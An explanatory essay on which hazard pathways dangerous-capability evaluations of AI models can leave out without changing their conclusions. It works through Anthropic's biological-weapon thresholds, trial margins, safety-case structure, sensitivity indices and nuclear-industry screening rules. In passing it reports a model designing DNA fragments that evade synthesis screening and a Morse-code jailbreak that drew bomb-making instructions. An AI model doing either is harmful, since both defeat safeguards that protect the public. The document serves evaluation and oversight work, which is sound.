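# Which secondary hazard pathways a dangerous-capability evaluation may omit without changing its conclusions

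## Dangerous-capability evaluations and what they leave out

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could help cause severe harm. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and outside laboratories also run some. The subjects include cyberattack, knowledge useful for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and the ability to act without human direction, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda by an international group of researchers.

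No set of tests can cover every route to such harm. Evaluators leave out routes they consider minor, along with weaker models and extra software, and usually justify this by saying that the missing work would not have changed the result. That is often true, but mistakes are hard to see because nobody has data from the skipped tests.

### From a test score to a decision

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who or what causes a harm, by what means, and with what help from AI. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring the dangerous capabilities of language models, requires a threat model because without one nobody can say which capabilities count as dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the major developers' threat models commonly involve their products helping someone build biological weapons, helping someone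 carry out cyberattacks, or automating AI research.

The evaluator then turns parts of the threat model into tasks that yield a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model that the company released in July, provides an example. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the few world-class specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

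Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test for CB-1 and set a threshold for a notable score on each. On two long tasks about acquiring a virus, the threshold was 0.80, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. On virology questions with images, the threshold was the experts' average of 0.221, and Opus 5 scored 0.59. In the third kind of test, a model has to design DNA fragments that get past the screening of gene-synthesis companies. Opus 5 did this for 7 of 10 target pathogens on at least one screening method, below the threshold of all ten.

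None of these marks is the threshold itself, so someone still has to judge whether the scores together show that a model has reached it. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It treated Opus 5 as having passed because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models it had already treated that way. This decision is a rule-in, meaning that the evaluator finds, or assumes as a precaution, that the system has reached a threshold of danger. Its consequences include software that blocks dangerous exchanges in real time and protection against theft of the model.

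Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 is below the CB-2 threshold. Opus 5 had passed a notable mark on both automated CB-2 tests, but Anthropic treats those tests as early indicators that cannot settle the question alone. It gave weight to a small trial in which models planned a protein-design project on their own. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the stronger model, delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another. Three runs, with an early version of Opus 5, are weak evidence for a finding this important. The comparison also depends on the judgment that Mythos 5 is itself below CB-2, which Anthropic had called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" a month earlier.

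The evaluation's conclusion is the resulting finding on which a decision about release or safeguards is based, such as "the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold". Developers publish conclusions in system cards and in risk reports, which may cover all of a company's models together. They can also use them in a safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define in *Safety cases for frontier AI* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operating context.

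A capability threshold is only a stand-in for risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that it often neglects factors outside the model, such as the threat landscape, which also affect how likely harm is.

### Hazard pathways

Safety engineers have older terms for the same material. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the standard definitions: a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. It treats "hazardous event" as roughly equivalent to what AI researchers call a threat model.

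A hazard pathway is a particular sequence of steps by which an AI system could contribute to severe harm, and one threat model may contain several. In the threat model behind CB-1, for example, a person with an undergraduate science degree uses an AI system to obtain a known weapon. One pathway includes a DNA order that a synthesis company fails to recognise as dangerous, while another uses a chemical agent and involves no DNA. The person is the same in both, but a test of one pathway may provide little evidence about the other.

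A secondary pathway is a known hazard pathway that the evaluator judges, perhaps wrongly, to add little to the main ones. Screening out a secondary pathway means dropping it from detailed analysis for a stated reason.

### What evaluators commonly leave out

The largest omission is a whole threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's safety policy, which listed capabilities that "could pose serious risks" but for which the company had set no threshold. Anthropic promised to keep assessing these capabilities and to set the thresholds in a later version. It said it was waiting because it was uncertain where to set them, not because it had found the risk to be small. A model could therefore stay below every threshold in the policy while one of the listed capabilities grew.

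Evaluators also leave out pathways within threat models they assess. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together, yet it did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming for Opus 5, in which people would try to get the model to help with such weapons. All five automated tests it lists for this threat area are biological. For chemical weapons, it points to monitoring and to classifiers that block the most serious content, but these safeguards don't measure what the model could do without them.

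A developer with many models may test only the strongest. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on results from Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is the less capable model. Google had found that Pro reached none of the company's "critical capability levels", its name for danger thresholds. Developers sometimes also apply results from a weaker system to a stronger one. OpenAI (2026) generally treats the safety results of GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model in a setting that applies more computing power in parallel. It tests the Pro version separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risk.

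The last item is auxiliary tools, meaning software or specialised models that the evaluated model can use, or that a person can use alongside it. One of Anthropic's CB-2 tests asked Opus 5 to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus shell would assemble correctly. Opus 5 did this first by reasoning alone, then with a specialised protein model, and then with data to train its own. Anthropic therefore tested one kind of tool with some care, but it allowed no internet access in any of these conditions, which excluded online databases and services that a real user would have. The card's description of the task states this restriction but includes no argument that it makes no difference. On the strict definition, the test therefore omits online tools without screening them out, because screening out requires a reason.

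### Screened out, out of scope, or never considered

From the outside a pathway that an evaluator screened out can look just like a pathway missing for some other cause.

Evaluators sometimes test a pathway and find that it is small, which is different from omitting it. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5, with its safeguards removed, could run an online influence campaign by itself, and found it well below the capability required. A critic can ask for the scores from such a test and dispute them, but if the evaluator screened the pathway out without testing it, the critic can dispute only the reason for doing so.

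An evaluator may also declare a hazard out of scope without making any claim about its size. Feakins and colleagues discuss a well-known safety-case proposal that covers only harms on the order of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This excludes the psychological harm a model could do by flattering its users, which could be common and serious without coming near that threshold. Feakins and colleagues ask who gets to draw such a boundary, and for AI the question has no settled answer.

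An evaluation can also omit pathways that nobody thought of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release, and no evaluator had considered the route and judged it minor. Evaluators can screen out a pathway only if they know about it, because they have to compare it with something. A list of screened-out pathways therefore gives no assurance about unknown ones.

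Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Without such a list, readers of a published evaluation often cannot tell whether the evaluator considered and dismissed an unmentioned pathway or never considered it.

### Why evaluators cannot test everything

Expert trials are expensive. An uplift trial measures how much an AI system adds by comparing people who have it with people who do not. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had access to Claude without its safeguards. Two contractors supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute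 found such a trial at only one of the seven developers it listed in July 2025, and that trial covered only the acquisition stage of one threat model.

Developers also release models too quickly for trials of this kind to keep up easily. In 2026 Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, with others in between. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists four cards published or updated between August 26 and September 24. Anthropic responds by reserving the most resource-intensive work for models that advance the frontier. It may skip uplift trials for other models because the trials are "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment". It did so for Opus 5, which had no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants.

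Evaluators would have to omit some pathways even with more money and time, because the list of possible pathways has no end. General-purpose systems serve many users in open-ended ways, and Buhl and colleagues call it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that some faults may appear only in real use, so testing before release would miss them.

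### Why an omission matters more for a claim of safety

If an evaluator finds one pathway by which a model gives serious help to a weapon-maker, the model is over the threshold regardless of what tests of other pathways would show. Those tests might reveal that the danger is wider than first thought, so omitting them leaves its size less certain but doesn't change the conclusion that the model is dangerous.

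The conclusion that a model is below the threshold is false if even one untested pathway exceeds it. When the threshold applies to total risk, several smaller untested pathways can also make the conclusion false if their combined risk is larger than the gap between the assessed result and the threshold.

Both situations appear in a single document on Opus 5. Skipping the uplift trials did little to weaken the CB-1 finding, because Anthropic had already assumed that the model had crossed the threshold and applied the safeguards. Anthropic says that determining exactly whether a model has crossed it matters less in such cases. The skipped trials could have affected the CB-2 finding. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment from September 2026, noted that the CB-2 rule-out for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 depended on human-intensive evaluations, the kind that Anthropic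 left out for Opus 5. More generally, *The Singapore Consensus* stated in 2025 that the tests then available could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

### Where an omission sits in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough". In their illustration, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must be below one in ten million. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence for those claims consists of test results, expert judgements and records. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as the version of the model, who has access to it and how long the case stays valid. A safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe until the developer has argued otherwise.

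A developer can leave things out of any of these parts. If it limits the objectives to a few areas of risk, as Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to do, it excludes whole threat models before testing begins. If it skips a trial or runs a test without internet access, the evidence is incomplete. If it excludes a use from the scope, the case no longer covers that use, although the developer may still have to explain how it will prevent it.

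A developer who leaves out a hazard pathway should include in the safety case's argument the claim that this pathway adds too little to change the conclusion. Without that claim, the smaller claims do not establish the objective. Suppose a case argues that a model is safe because it falls below a biological threshold and a cyber threshold. This argument does not cover chemical weapons. The developer can fill the gap by claiming that the model's chemical abilities add little, and by supporting that claim with a comparison to a model it has tested or with an expert's estimate. A reviewer can then challenge the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without an argument explaining why that evidence is enough. A reviewer of such a case can check every test in it and still not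 learn which pathways the developer decided to leave out.

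## When an omission leaves the conclusion unchanged

Omitting a pathway leaves the conclusion unchanged if the pathway would add less than the margin, which is the distance between the assessed result and the threshold. The pathway's size relative to other pathways doesn't determine this. A one-point pathway can overturn the conclusion when the assessed result is half a point below the threshold, while a ten-point pathway can't when the result is eighty points below.

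### The test

Call the risk from the pathways that the evaluator assessed *K*, for kept. Call the risk that the omitted pathways would pose by themselves *O*. The two groups may also affect each other, so that having both available is more or less dangerous than adding them up would suggest. Call that difference the interaction, *I*. Then

total risk = *K* + *O* + *I*

An omission leaves the conclusion unchanged if the total falls on the same side of the threshold, *T*, as *K* alone does. All four quantities must be in the same unit, such as a probability of harm per year or a score on the same test.

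Nobody knows these quantities exactly, but a rule-out needs only an upper bound on each. If the upper bounds on *K*, *O* and *I* add up to less than *T*, the system is below the threshold. The bounds can be crude. An evaluator with a margin of 40 who can show that *O* and *I* together are at most 10 doesn't need to know their true total. If the bounds add up to more than *T*, the conclusion may still be true, but the evaluator has not shown it. Combining bounds also lowers confidence. If each of the three has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold could be as low as 85%.

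The interaction *I* can be negative. If an attacker needs only one working plan, a second plan adds less than it would be worth by itself, so *K* + *O* overstates the total and the evaluator can safely count *I* as zero. When one pathway supplies what another lacks, *I* is positive and *K* + *O* is too low.

Small omissions can add up even when pathways don't interact. In an invented example, the threshold is 100 and the kept risk is 60, which leaves a margin of 40. The evaluator may screen out any pathway that contributes less than a cut-off of 5. Ten pathways each contribute just under 5, so the evaluator applies the cut-off correctly and omits them all. Together they contribute almost 50, so the total can reach almost 110 and the rule-out is wrong.

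If the unit is one chance in a billion per year, the threshold of 100 equals one in ten million, the objective in Buhl and colleagues' example safety case. Adding the pathways' probabilities does not understate the combined risk, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. This holds even when the events are linked, provided that each estimate already allows for the other pathways being available.

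The evaluator can repair the example with a cumulative cap, a limit on what all the screened-out pathways may contribute together. Here the cap has to be 40 at most. A cut-off of 5 then leaves room for eight pathways, and a cut-off of 4 leaves room for ten. A cut-off without a cap gives no guarantee, because enough small pathways will add up to more than any margin. Its effect also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the pathways. With a cut-off of 5, a pathway worth 20 stays in the analysis, but the same pathway split into five variants worth 4 each is left out. Assessors in older industries that use numerical cut-offs face the same problem.

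### Why a further hazard cannot overturn a rule-in

Adding hazards can overturn a rule-out but not a rule-in, because *O* and *I* together are never less than zero. If *K* is above the threshold, the total is too.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses this reasoning. It covers Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, but for the trial in which people plan a biological attack, it gives results from Claude Opus 4, a 2025 predecessor. Anthropic had decided that any model with general capabilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's would get its stronger safeguards (AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3). A new trial of Opus 4.6 could not have led to stricter treatment under that rule. Anthropic reserved such trials for models below the frontier, for which it still had to choose between ASL-3 and the lighter ASL-2. Its later policy of reserving them for models that advance the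 frontier also directs spending to trials whose results could change the conclusion.

The asymmetry applies to omitted hazards, not to omitted obstacles. If an evaluator leaves out something that makes the harm harder to carry out, *K* is too high and the rule-in may be false. Much of what separates a written plan for a weapon from the weapon itself is tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that is hard to put into words. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology protocols in a real laboratory, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude helped. But the internet-only participants also did surprisingly well, so the pilot offered little support for the idea that laboratory skill is the obstacle. With only eight people and easy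 protocols, it could hardly have settled the matter.

An evaluator who stops at the rule-in may also design the wrong safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic began running classifiers that block dangerous biological content on its ASL-3 models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run until April 2026 on the company's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models and rate them. Roughly 50,000 people had unfiltered access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The same setting switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later had the transcripts searched by a model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the models. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have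 served harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

The rule-in for Opus 4 was never in doubt during those eleven months. A study of contractor access would have changed where the classifiers ran, but not that conclusion.

### A maximum and a sum

Whether an omission matters also depends on how the conclusion combines the items it covers. An evaluator needs the maximum across the company's models to decide whether any of them reaches the threshold, but needs the sum to estimate how much risk they all pose.

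These questions have opposite answers in the invented example. If the numbers are model scores, with the strongest model at 60 and ten weaker models at just under 5 each, no model reaches 100, and adding a thousand more weak models would not change that. If the numbers are amounts of risk, they add up to almost 110.

When a conclusion depends on a maximum, the evaluator can use a dominance argument to omit separate analysis of an item if an assessed item is at least as dangerous in every relevant respect. This condition is hard to meet, even within one family of models. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the more capable Opus 4.6. In its February report, Anthropic therefore used the maximum score on each test, reporting the highest score from any other model where that was higher, instead of relying only on the model with the best overall reputation.

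Dominance, meaning that no omitted model is more dangerous than the assessed one, gives a much weaker result for total risk. With ten omitted models, the total could still be eleven times the assessed risk, even if the models' risks don't interact. The evaluator also needs to know how many omitted models there are, how widely people use them and how well their safeguards work.

Anthropic takes on the second kind of question, describing its February report as a risk assessment of all the company's activities, including models it runs only internally. But in the section on automated research and development, it covers every model except Opus 4.6 in one sentence. Its reason, that the others have weaker general capabilities, is an argument about the maximum.

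The argument is reasonable for this threat. Anthropic is concerned about a model that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. Ten models that each fall far short of this could not do it together unless they made up for one another's weaknesses. The argument would be much weaker for help with biological weapons, where every model has its own users and a weaker model may have lighter safeguards. Anthropic did not use it there, and instead analysed the most capable model under ASL-3 safeguards and, separately, the most capable one under ASL-2.

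### When two weak aids are strong together

The interaction is easy to forget because an evaluator can measure *K* and *O* without observing it. But it can be large, as in another invented example where a task has two steps and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the other. An AI model succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and at the second with probability 0.05. A specialised tool succeeds at the first with probability 0.05 and at the second with probability 0.9.

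| What the person uses | Step one | Step two | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| Tool alone | 0.05 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| Model for step one, tool for step two | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |

In the terms of the test, *K* is 4.5, *O* is 4.5 and *I* is 72. If the threshold is 50%, an evaluator who tested the model and the tool separately would add the two results, get 9%, and report a figure well below the threshold. The true figure is 81%. A test of the omitted item by itself, however thorough, is therefore poor evidence that leaving it out is harmless.

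The direct remedy is to test combinations of aids. Two aids require four versions of the task (with neither, with each alone, and with both), but ten aids require 1,024, more than any evaluator will run with human participants.

An easier remedy is to look for a bottleneck. Suppose the task also has a third step that succeeds at most 5% of the time, whether a person uses the model, any available tool, or both. The whole task then can't succeed more than 5% of the time, however well the aids divide up the other two steps, so the evaluator has bounded the interaction without measuring it. But the bound requires evidence about the third step for every aid a person might have, including their own skill, and it fails once someone releases a tool that performs that step well. This arithmetic also doesn't show how much real biological tools add, which requires separate evidence.

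### First-order and total-order indices

Engineers draw the same distinction formally when they simplify computer models of complicated systems. A model may have dozens of uncertain inputs, and the engineer wants to know which can be held constant. Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in the model's output comes from each input. Sobol' introduced the indices used for this in 1993, and Homma and Saltelli added the total-order version in 1996, according to *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024).

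The first-order index of an input *X*₁ measures the effect of *X*₁ alone. It is the variance of *E*[*Y* | *X*₁] divided by the variance of *Y*. To calculate it, the engineer holds *X*₁ at one value, averages *Y* over all the other inputs, and measures how much this average changes as *X*₁ changes.

To calculate the total-order index, the engineer holds every input except *X*₁ constant, measures how much *Y* still varies as *X*₁ changes, and averages the result over the possible settings of the other inputs. Dividing this average by the variance of *Y* gives the index, which includes every interaction involving *X*₁.

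The simplest example of the difference is *Y* = *X*₁ × *X*₂, where the two inputs vary independently and each average zero.

- For the first-order index, hold *X*₁ at any value. The average of *Y* is that value times the average of *X*₂, which is zero. The average never moves, so the index of *X*₁ is 0. By symmetry the index of *X*₂ is also 0.
- For the total-order index, hold *X*₂ constant. The variance of *Y* is then *X*₂² times the variance of *X*₁. Averaged over *X*₂, this is the variance of *X*₁ times the variance of *X*₂, which is the entire variance of *Y*. The index of *X*₁ is 1, and so is that of *X*₂.

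An engineer who looked only at the first-order indices would conclude that neither input matters. But holding either one at its average would make *Y* zero every time.

This is why the two indices have different uses. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) presents first-order indices as the measure for ranking inputs by importance and total-order indices as the measure for "factor fixing", the practice of holding an unimportant input at a set value. Only the total-order index can justify fixing an input. *sensobol* (2021), which describes a software package for these calculations, explains that an input with a total-order index of zero passes no uncertainty on to the output.

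An evaluator usually omits several things at once, so the index for a group is even more useful. *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2021) defines a total-order index for any set of inputs, which includes the set's interactions with everything outside it. When the inputs are independent, this index is never larger than the sum of the members' own total-order indices, because each interaction that involves the group is already counted in at least one member's index. An evaluator can therefore add up small total-order indices and compare the sum with a cumulative cap, but can't do this with small first-order indices, as the product example shows.

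The analogy with AI evaluations fails in an important way. An engineer who fixes an input keeps it in the model at a realistic value, whereas an evaluator who omits a tool removes it from the test. If every attacker already has the tool, its availability doesn't vary, so its index is zero. A low index justifies holding the tool's availability constant but not removing the tool, because a test without it may give a score far below what attackers can achieve.

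The method also works best with independent inputs. When inputs are correlated, an interaction can make a negative contribution, and *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* notes that the indices then become ambiguous as measures of importance. Attackers' resources are probably correlated, since a group with money for specialist software is also likely to have trained people. *sensobol* adds that variance may be a poor summary of uncertainty when the output is highly skewed, as it is for catastrophic risk, where most years bring no harm and a few bring very great harm.

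### The margin in a real trial

Anthropic has published enough numbers from its trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon to attempt the calculation. In the February 2026 report, the ASL-3 threshold is 2.8 times the score of the control group, which worked without Claude. That group averaged 25%, so the threshold is 70%.

| Group | Average score | Multiple of control | Points below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
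| Internet only | 25% | 1 | 45 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 28 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 7 |

An omitted aid would have to add 28 points to bring Sonnet 4 to the threshold, which is more than the 21 points gained by replacing it with Opus 4, a clearly stronger model. For Opus 4, an aid worth 7 points would be enough. Omitting the same tool, or the same extra day of work, could therefore leave the conclusion unchanged for Sonnet 4 but change it for Opus 4.

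Anthropic made a claim of this kind when it released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025. The trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further testing but didn't expect it to change the determination that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. The 28-point margin made that expectation sensible, at least on the averages, but the same claim about Opus 4 would have been hard to defend.

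The figures of 28 and 7 points assume that the aid helps only the people who have Claude. If an aid helps everyone, the measured danger can fall even though all the plans improve, because the threshold is a multiple of the control score. For example, if better software added 5 points to every group, the control group would rise to 30%, the threshold would rise to 84%, and Opus 4 would fall from 2.53 times the control score to 2.27. The lower ratio correctly measures how much Claude adds to what people could do without it, but it is misleading as a measure of how capable an attacker with Claude would be. In 2025 Anthropic also had a second threshold that avoids part of this problem. It expected significant additional risk at five times the control score or at a raw score of 80%. Since five times 25% is more than 100%, only the raw score could have applied, and Opus 4 was 17 points below it.

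#### What the ± means

Anthropic does not define the ± in the February table or in its earlier account of the trial. The definition matters a lot here because the control score has its own ± of 13%, which the February table omits, and each point of error in that score moves the threshold by 2.8 points.

The ± may be a standard deviation, which describes how far individual participants' scores spread around the average. With about nine people in a group, the average would then be uncertain by about a third as much, or roughly 4 points, and the threshold by about 12 points. The 28-point gap for Sonnet 4 would have a standard error of about 13, putting Sonnet 4 a little more than two standard errors below the threshold. The 7-point gap for Opus 4 would have a similar error, so the trial couldn't distinguish Opus 4 from a model at the threshold.

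The ± could instead be a 95% confidence interval for the average. The control group's true average could then be as low as 12%, which would put the threshold at about 34%, below Sonnet 4's 42%. Combining the errors gives a gap of 28 points between Sonnet 4 and the threshold, plus or minus 38. On this reading, the trial alone doesn't establish that Sonnet 4 is below the threshold, even if the evaluator omitted nothing.

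The test for a rule-out requires upper bounds, so the 28-point figure overstates the margin on either reading. How much it overstates the margin depends on a definition that Anthropic does not give.

#### The other evidence

Both decisions rested on more than the trial. Anthropic called text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios, which also involve tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. Every participant in the trial, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error. Specialists from Deloitte questioned both models over three days and noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. They found some improvement with Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harms significantly.

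Anthropic also ran two long virology tasks, with a score below 50% counting towards a rule-out and a score above 80% towards a rule-in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle range, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. The rule-out of Sonnet 4 therefore depended more on the trial and the specialists than on these tasks.

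Opus 4's result would have been acceptable by the trial's threshold alone, since 2.53 is less than 2.8. Anthropic decided that this was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 and applied the safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic was right to be cautious about a margin of 7 points in a trial this small. It did not have to identify which missing aid might close the gap, because an ordinary one could.

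A conclusion that draws on several tests has a margin for each one. In the February report's column for models under ASL-2, the figure for the first virology task is Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 0.76, which is higher than Sonnet 4's and just below the threshold of 0.8. Only a remarkable tool would add 28 points in the planning trial, but an ordinary one could add 0.04 on the virology task. Anthropic combines its tests by judgement rather than by formula, so nobody can say which of these margins an omission has to stay within.

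### Ratings without a margin

Many conclusions about AI risk are not expressed as numbers. In the summary of its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It rated sabotage by its models and help with known weapons "very low but not negligible". The summary doesn't give the probability at which "very low" becomes "low", or how far below that point each risk lies. The invariance test needs both figures, and without them readers can't check a developer's claim that an omitted pathway would not change the rating.

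Numerical evidence does not necessarily show whether an omission would change a conclusion. On one suite of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model, with better tooling, could probably replace such a researcher within three months, and none of them thought so. Anthropic's rating of "very low" evidently depended more on the survey and other judgements than on the score, and it does not indicate how much an omitted tool or field of research would have to add to change it.

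METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to some non-public material for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR wrote that it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

An omission did change one of these ratings. The February report had not considered the human feedback platforms on which the classifiers were switched off. In August, as The Next Web reported, Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Anthropic still considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but said that finding it made it more likely that similar problems existed. The omitted route, together with what it suggested about routes still unknown, therefore raised the assessed risk by more than the margin below the next rating. Readers of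 the February report could not have seen how small that margin was.

Risk ratings expressed in words are also difficult to add. In the August report Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that its models act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and presented the higher rating as an allowance for uncertainty. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the total could not have been "very low" in any case, because Anthropic had rated one component, misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, as "low". This follows because a total is at least as large as its largest part. But nothing Anthropic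 published with the ratings establishes whether three risks rated "low" still make a total that is "low".

The margin below a danger threshold can also shrink while the wording of the conclusion stays the same. In September 2026, the US broadcaster WDBO carried a statement from Anthropic that its 2025 models had been "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research. For its current models, Anthropic said, "the evidence is no longer certain". An evaluator could have omitted many minor aids when testing the 2025 models without endangering that conclusion. The same omissions need a new justification for the 2026 models, and an evaluator cannot work out how many are still safe from "well below" because it is not a figure.

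## How other industries screen out small contributors

Nuclear engineers, waste-disposal planners and assessors of contaminated land all use written rules to leave small hazards out of detailed analysis. Depending on the rule, they compare a small hazard with a fixed number, the largest hazard, the total risk, or the decision that the assessment supports. Only the last comparison applies the margin test directly. The others are easier to make, but each can fail.

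### Nuclear power: reasons first, then numbers

A probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant starts from events that could disrupt the plant, such as a burst pipe or an earthquake. Analysts trace the equipment failures and human errors that could follow, and calculate how often these would damage the reactor core. This figure is called the core damage frequency. In the United States, plant owners can use such an assessment to support a request to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change a plant or how it runs.

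When the assessment lacks a hazard that bears on the change, the owner can add the hazard, narrow the change so that the hazard no longer matters, or show that the hazard would not affect the NRC's decision. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how to show this. It calls a hazard significant if considering it could affect the decision, which is the same as the margin test.

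The analyst usually looks first for a qualitative reason to drop a hazard. At a desert site, for example, avalanches need no frequency estimate. The analyst can also drop a hazard that cannot occur close enough to the plant to affect it, or one that the analysis of another hazard already covers. The reason has to hold separately for each operating state of the plant, because a hazard that is harmless at full power may be dangerous during a shutdown.

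Drouin and colleagues reject screening out a hazard on the grounds that the plant meets its design requirements for that hazard, or that the operators would step in and prevent the accident. A plant can meet the requirements and still have a core damage frequency from the hazard that is too high to screen out. Operators can fail, so the analyst has to estimate how often they would.

If no qualitative reason justifies screening out a hazard, the analyst estimates its size, starting with a pessimistic calculation. For a fire in one area, the analyst can use the highest credible frequency and assume that the fire destroys all the equipment there and that the sprinklers don't help. Drouin and colleagues call this a bounding analysis if it covers the worst credible outcome and its likelihood. If the result is still small, the analyst can stop. Otherwise, the analyst replaces some of the pessimistic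 assumptions with realistic ones and recalculates.

The bound must cover everything missing from the assessment. If the assessment omits pipe breaks of every size, for example, studying only breaks from 8 to 24 inches does not give a bound, because a smaller or larger break could have a worse outcome.

Drouin and colleagues give examples of numerical cut-offs. Three of them apply to initiating events, the events that start an accident:

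| Frequency below | Other conditions for dropping the event |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million per year | Less than 10% of the core damage frequency from internal events, and no core damage unless at least two independent sets of safety equipment also fail |
| 1 in 10 million per year | Less than 1% of the core damage frequency from internal events, and no direct core damage or route past the containment |
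| 1 in 100 million per year | None |

Internal events begin with a failure inside the plant, such as a burst pipe. An event that leaves more barriers intact can be more frequent and still be screened out. Because the rule uses percentages of total risk, it is stricter for a safer plant, where a risk of one in a million might be a large part of the total.

An analyst may drop an external hazard, such as flooding, if the most severe version that the nuclear plant was designed for occurs less than once in 100,000 years and has less than a one in ten chance of damaging the core. Together, these limits mean less than one core damage accident in a million years. Both estimates must be demonstrably conservative. The analyst must then check milder versions, because a flood that occurs every hundred years may add more risk than a far larger one that almost never occurs.

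Analysts can also compare a hazard with one they have already assessed. Drouin and colleagues let them omit the hazard being compared if its consequences are no worse and its frequency is at least a hundred times lower, after accounting for uncertainty in both estimates. This adds a numerical gap to a dominance argument, which alone does little to limit the total risk from omitted hazards. With the gap, ten omitted hazards add at most 10% to the risk from the assessed one.

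### Capping what the analysts leave out

Individual cut-offs don't prevent many small hazards from adding up, as the example of ten pathways with a cut-off of 5 showed. Nuclear assessors therefore also cap the total they screen out. For accident sequences, Drouin and colleagues set the individual cut-off at 1% of the core damage frequency from the hazard in question and the cap at 5%. Six sequences at 0.9% each would pass the cut-off but total 5.4%, so the analyst would have to lower the cut-off. Drouin and colleagues add that the cap stops anyone from dividing a sequence into pieces small enough to drop.

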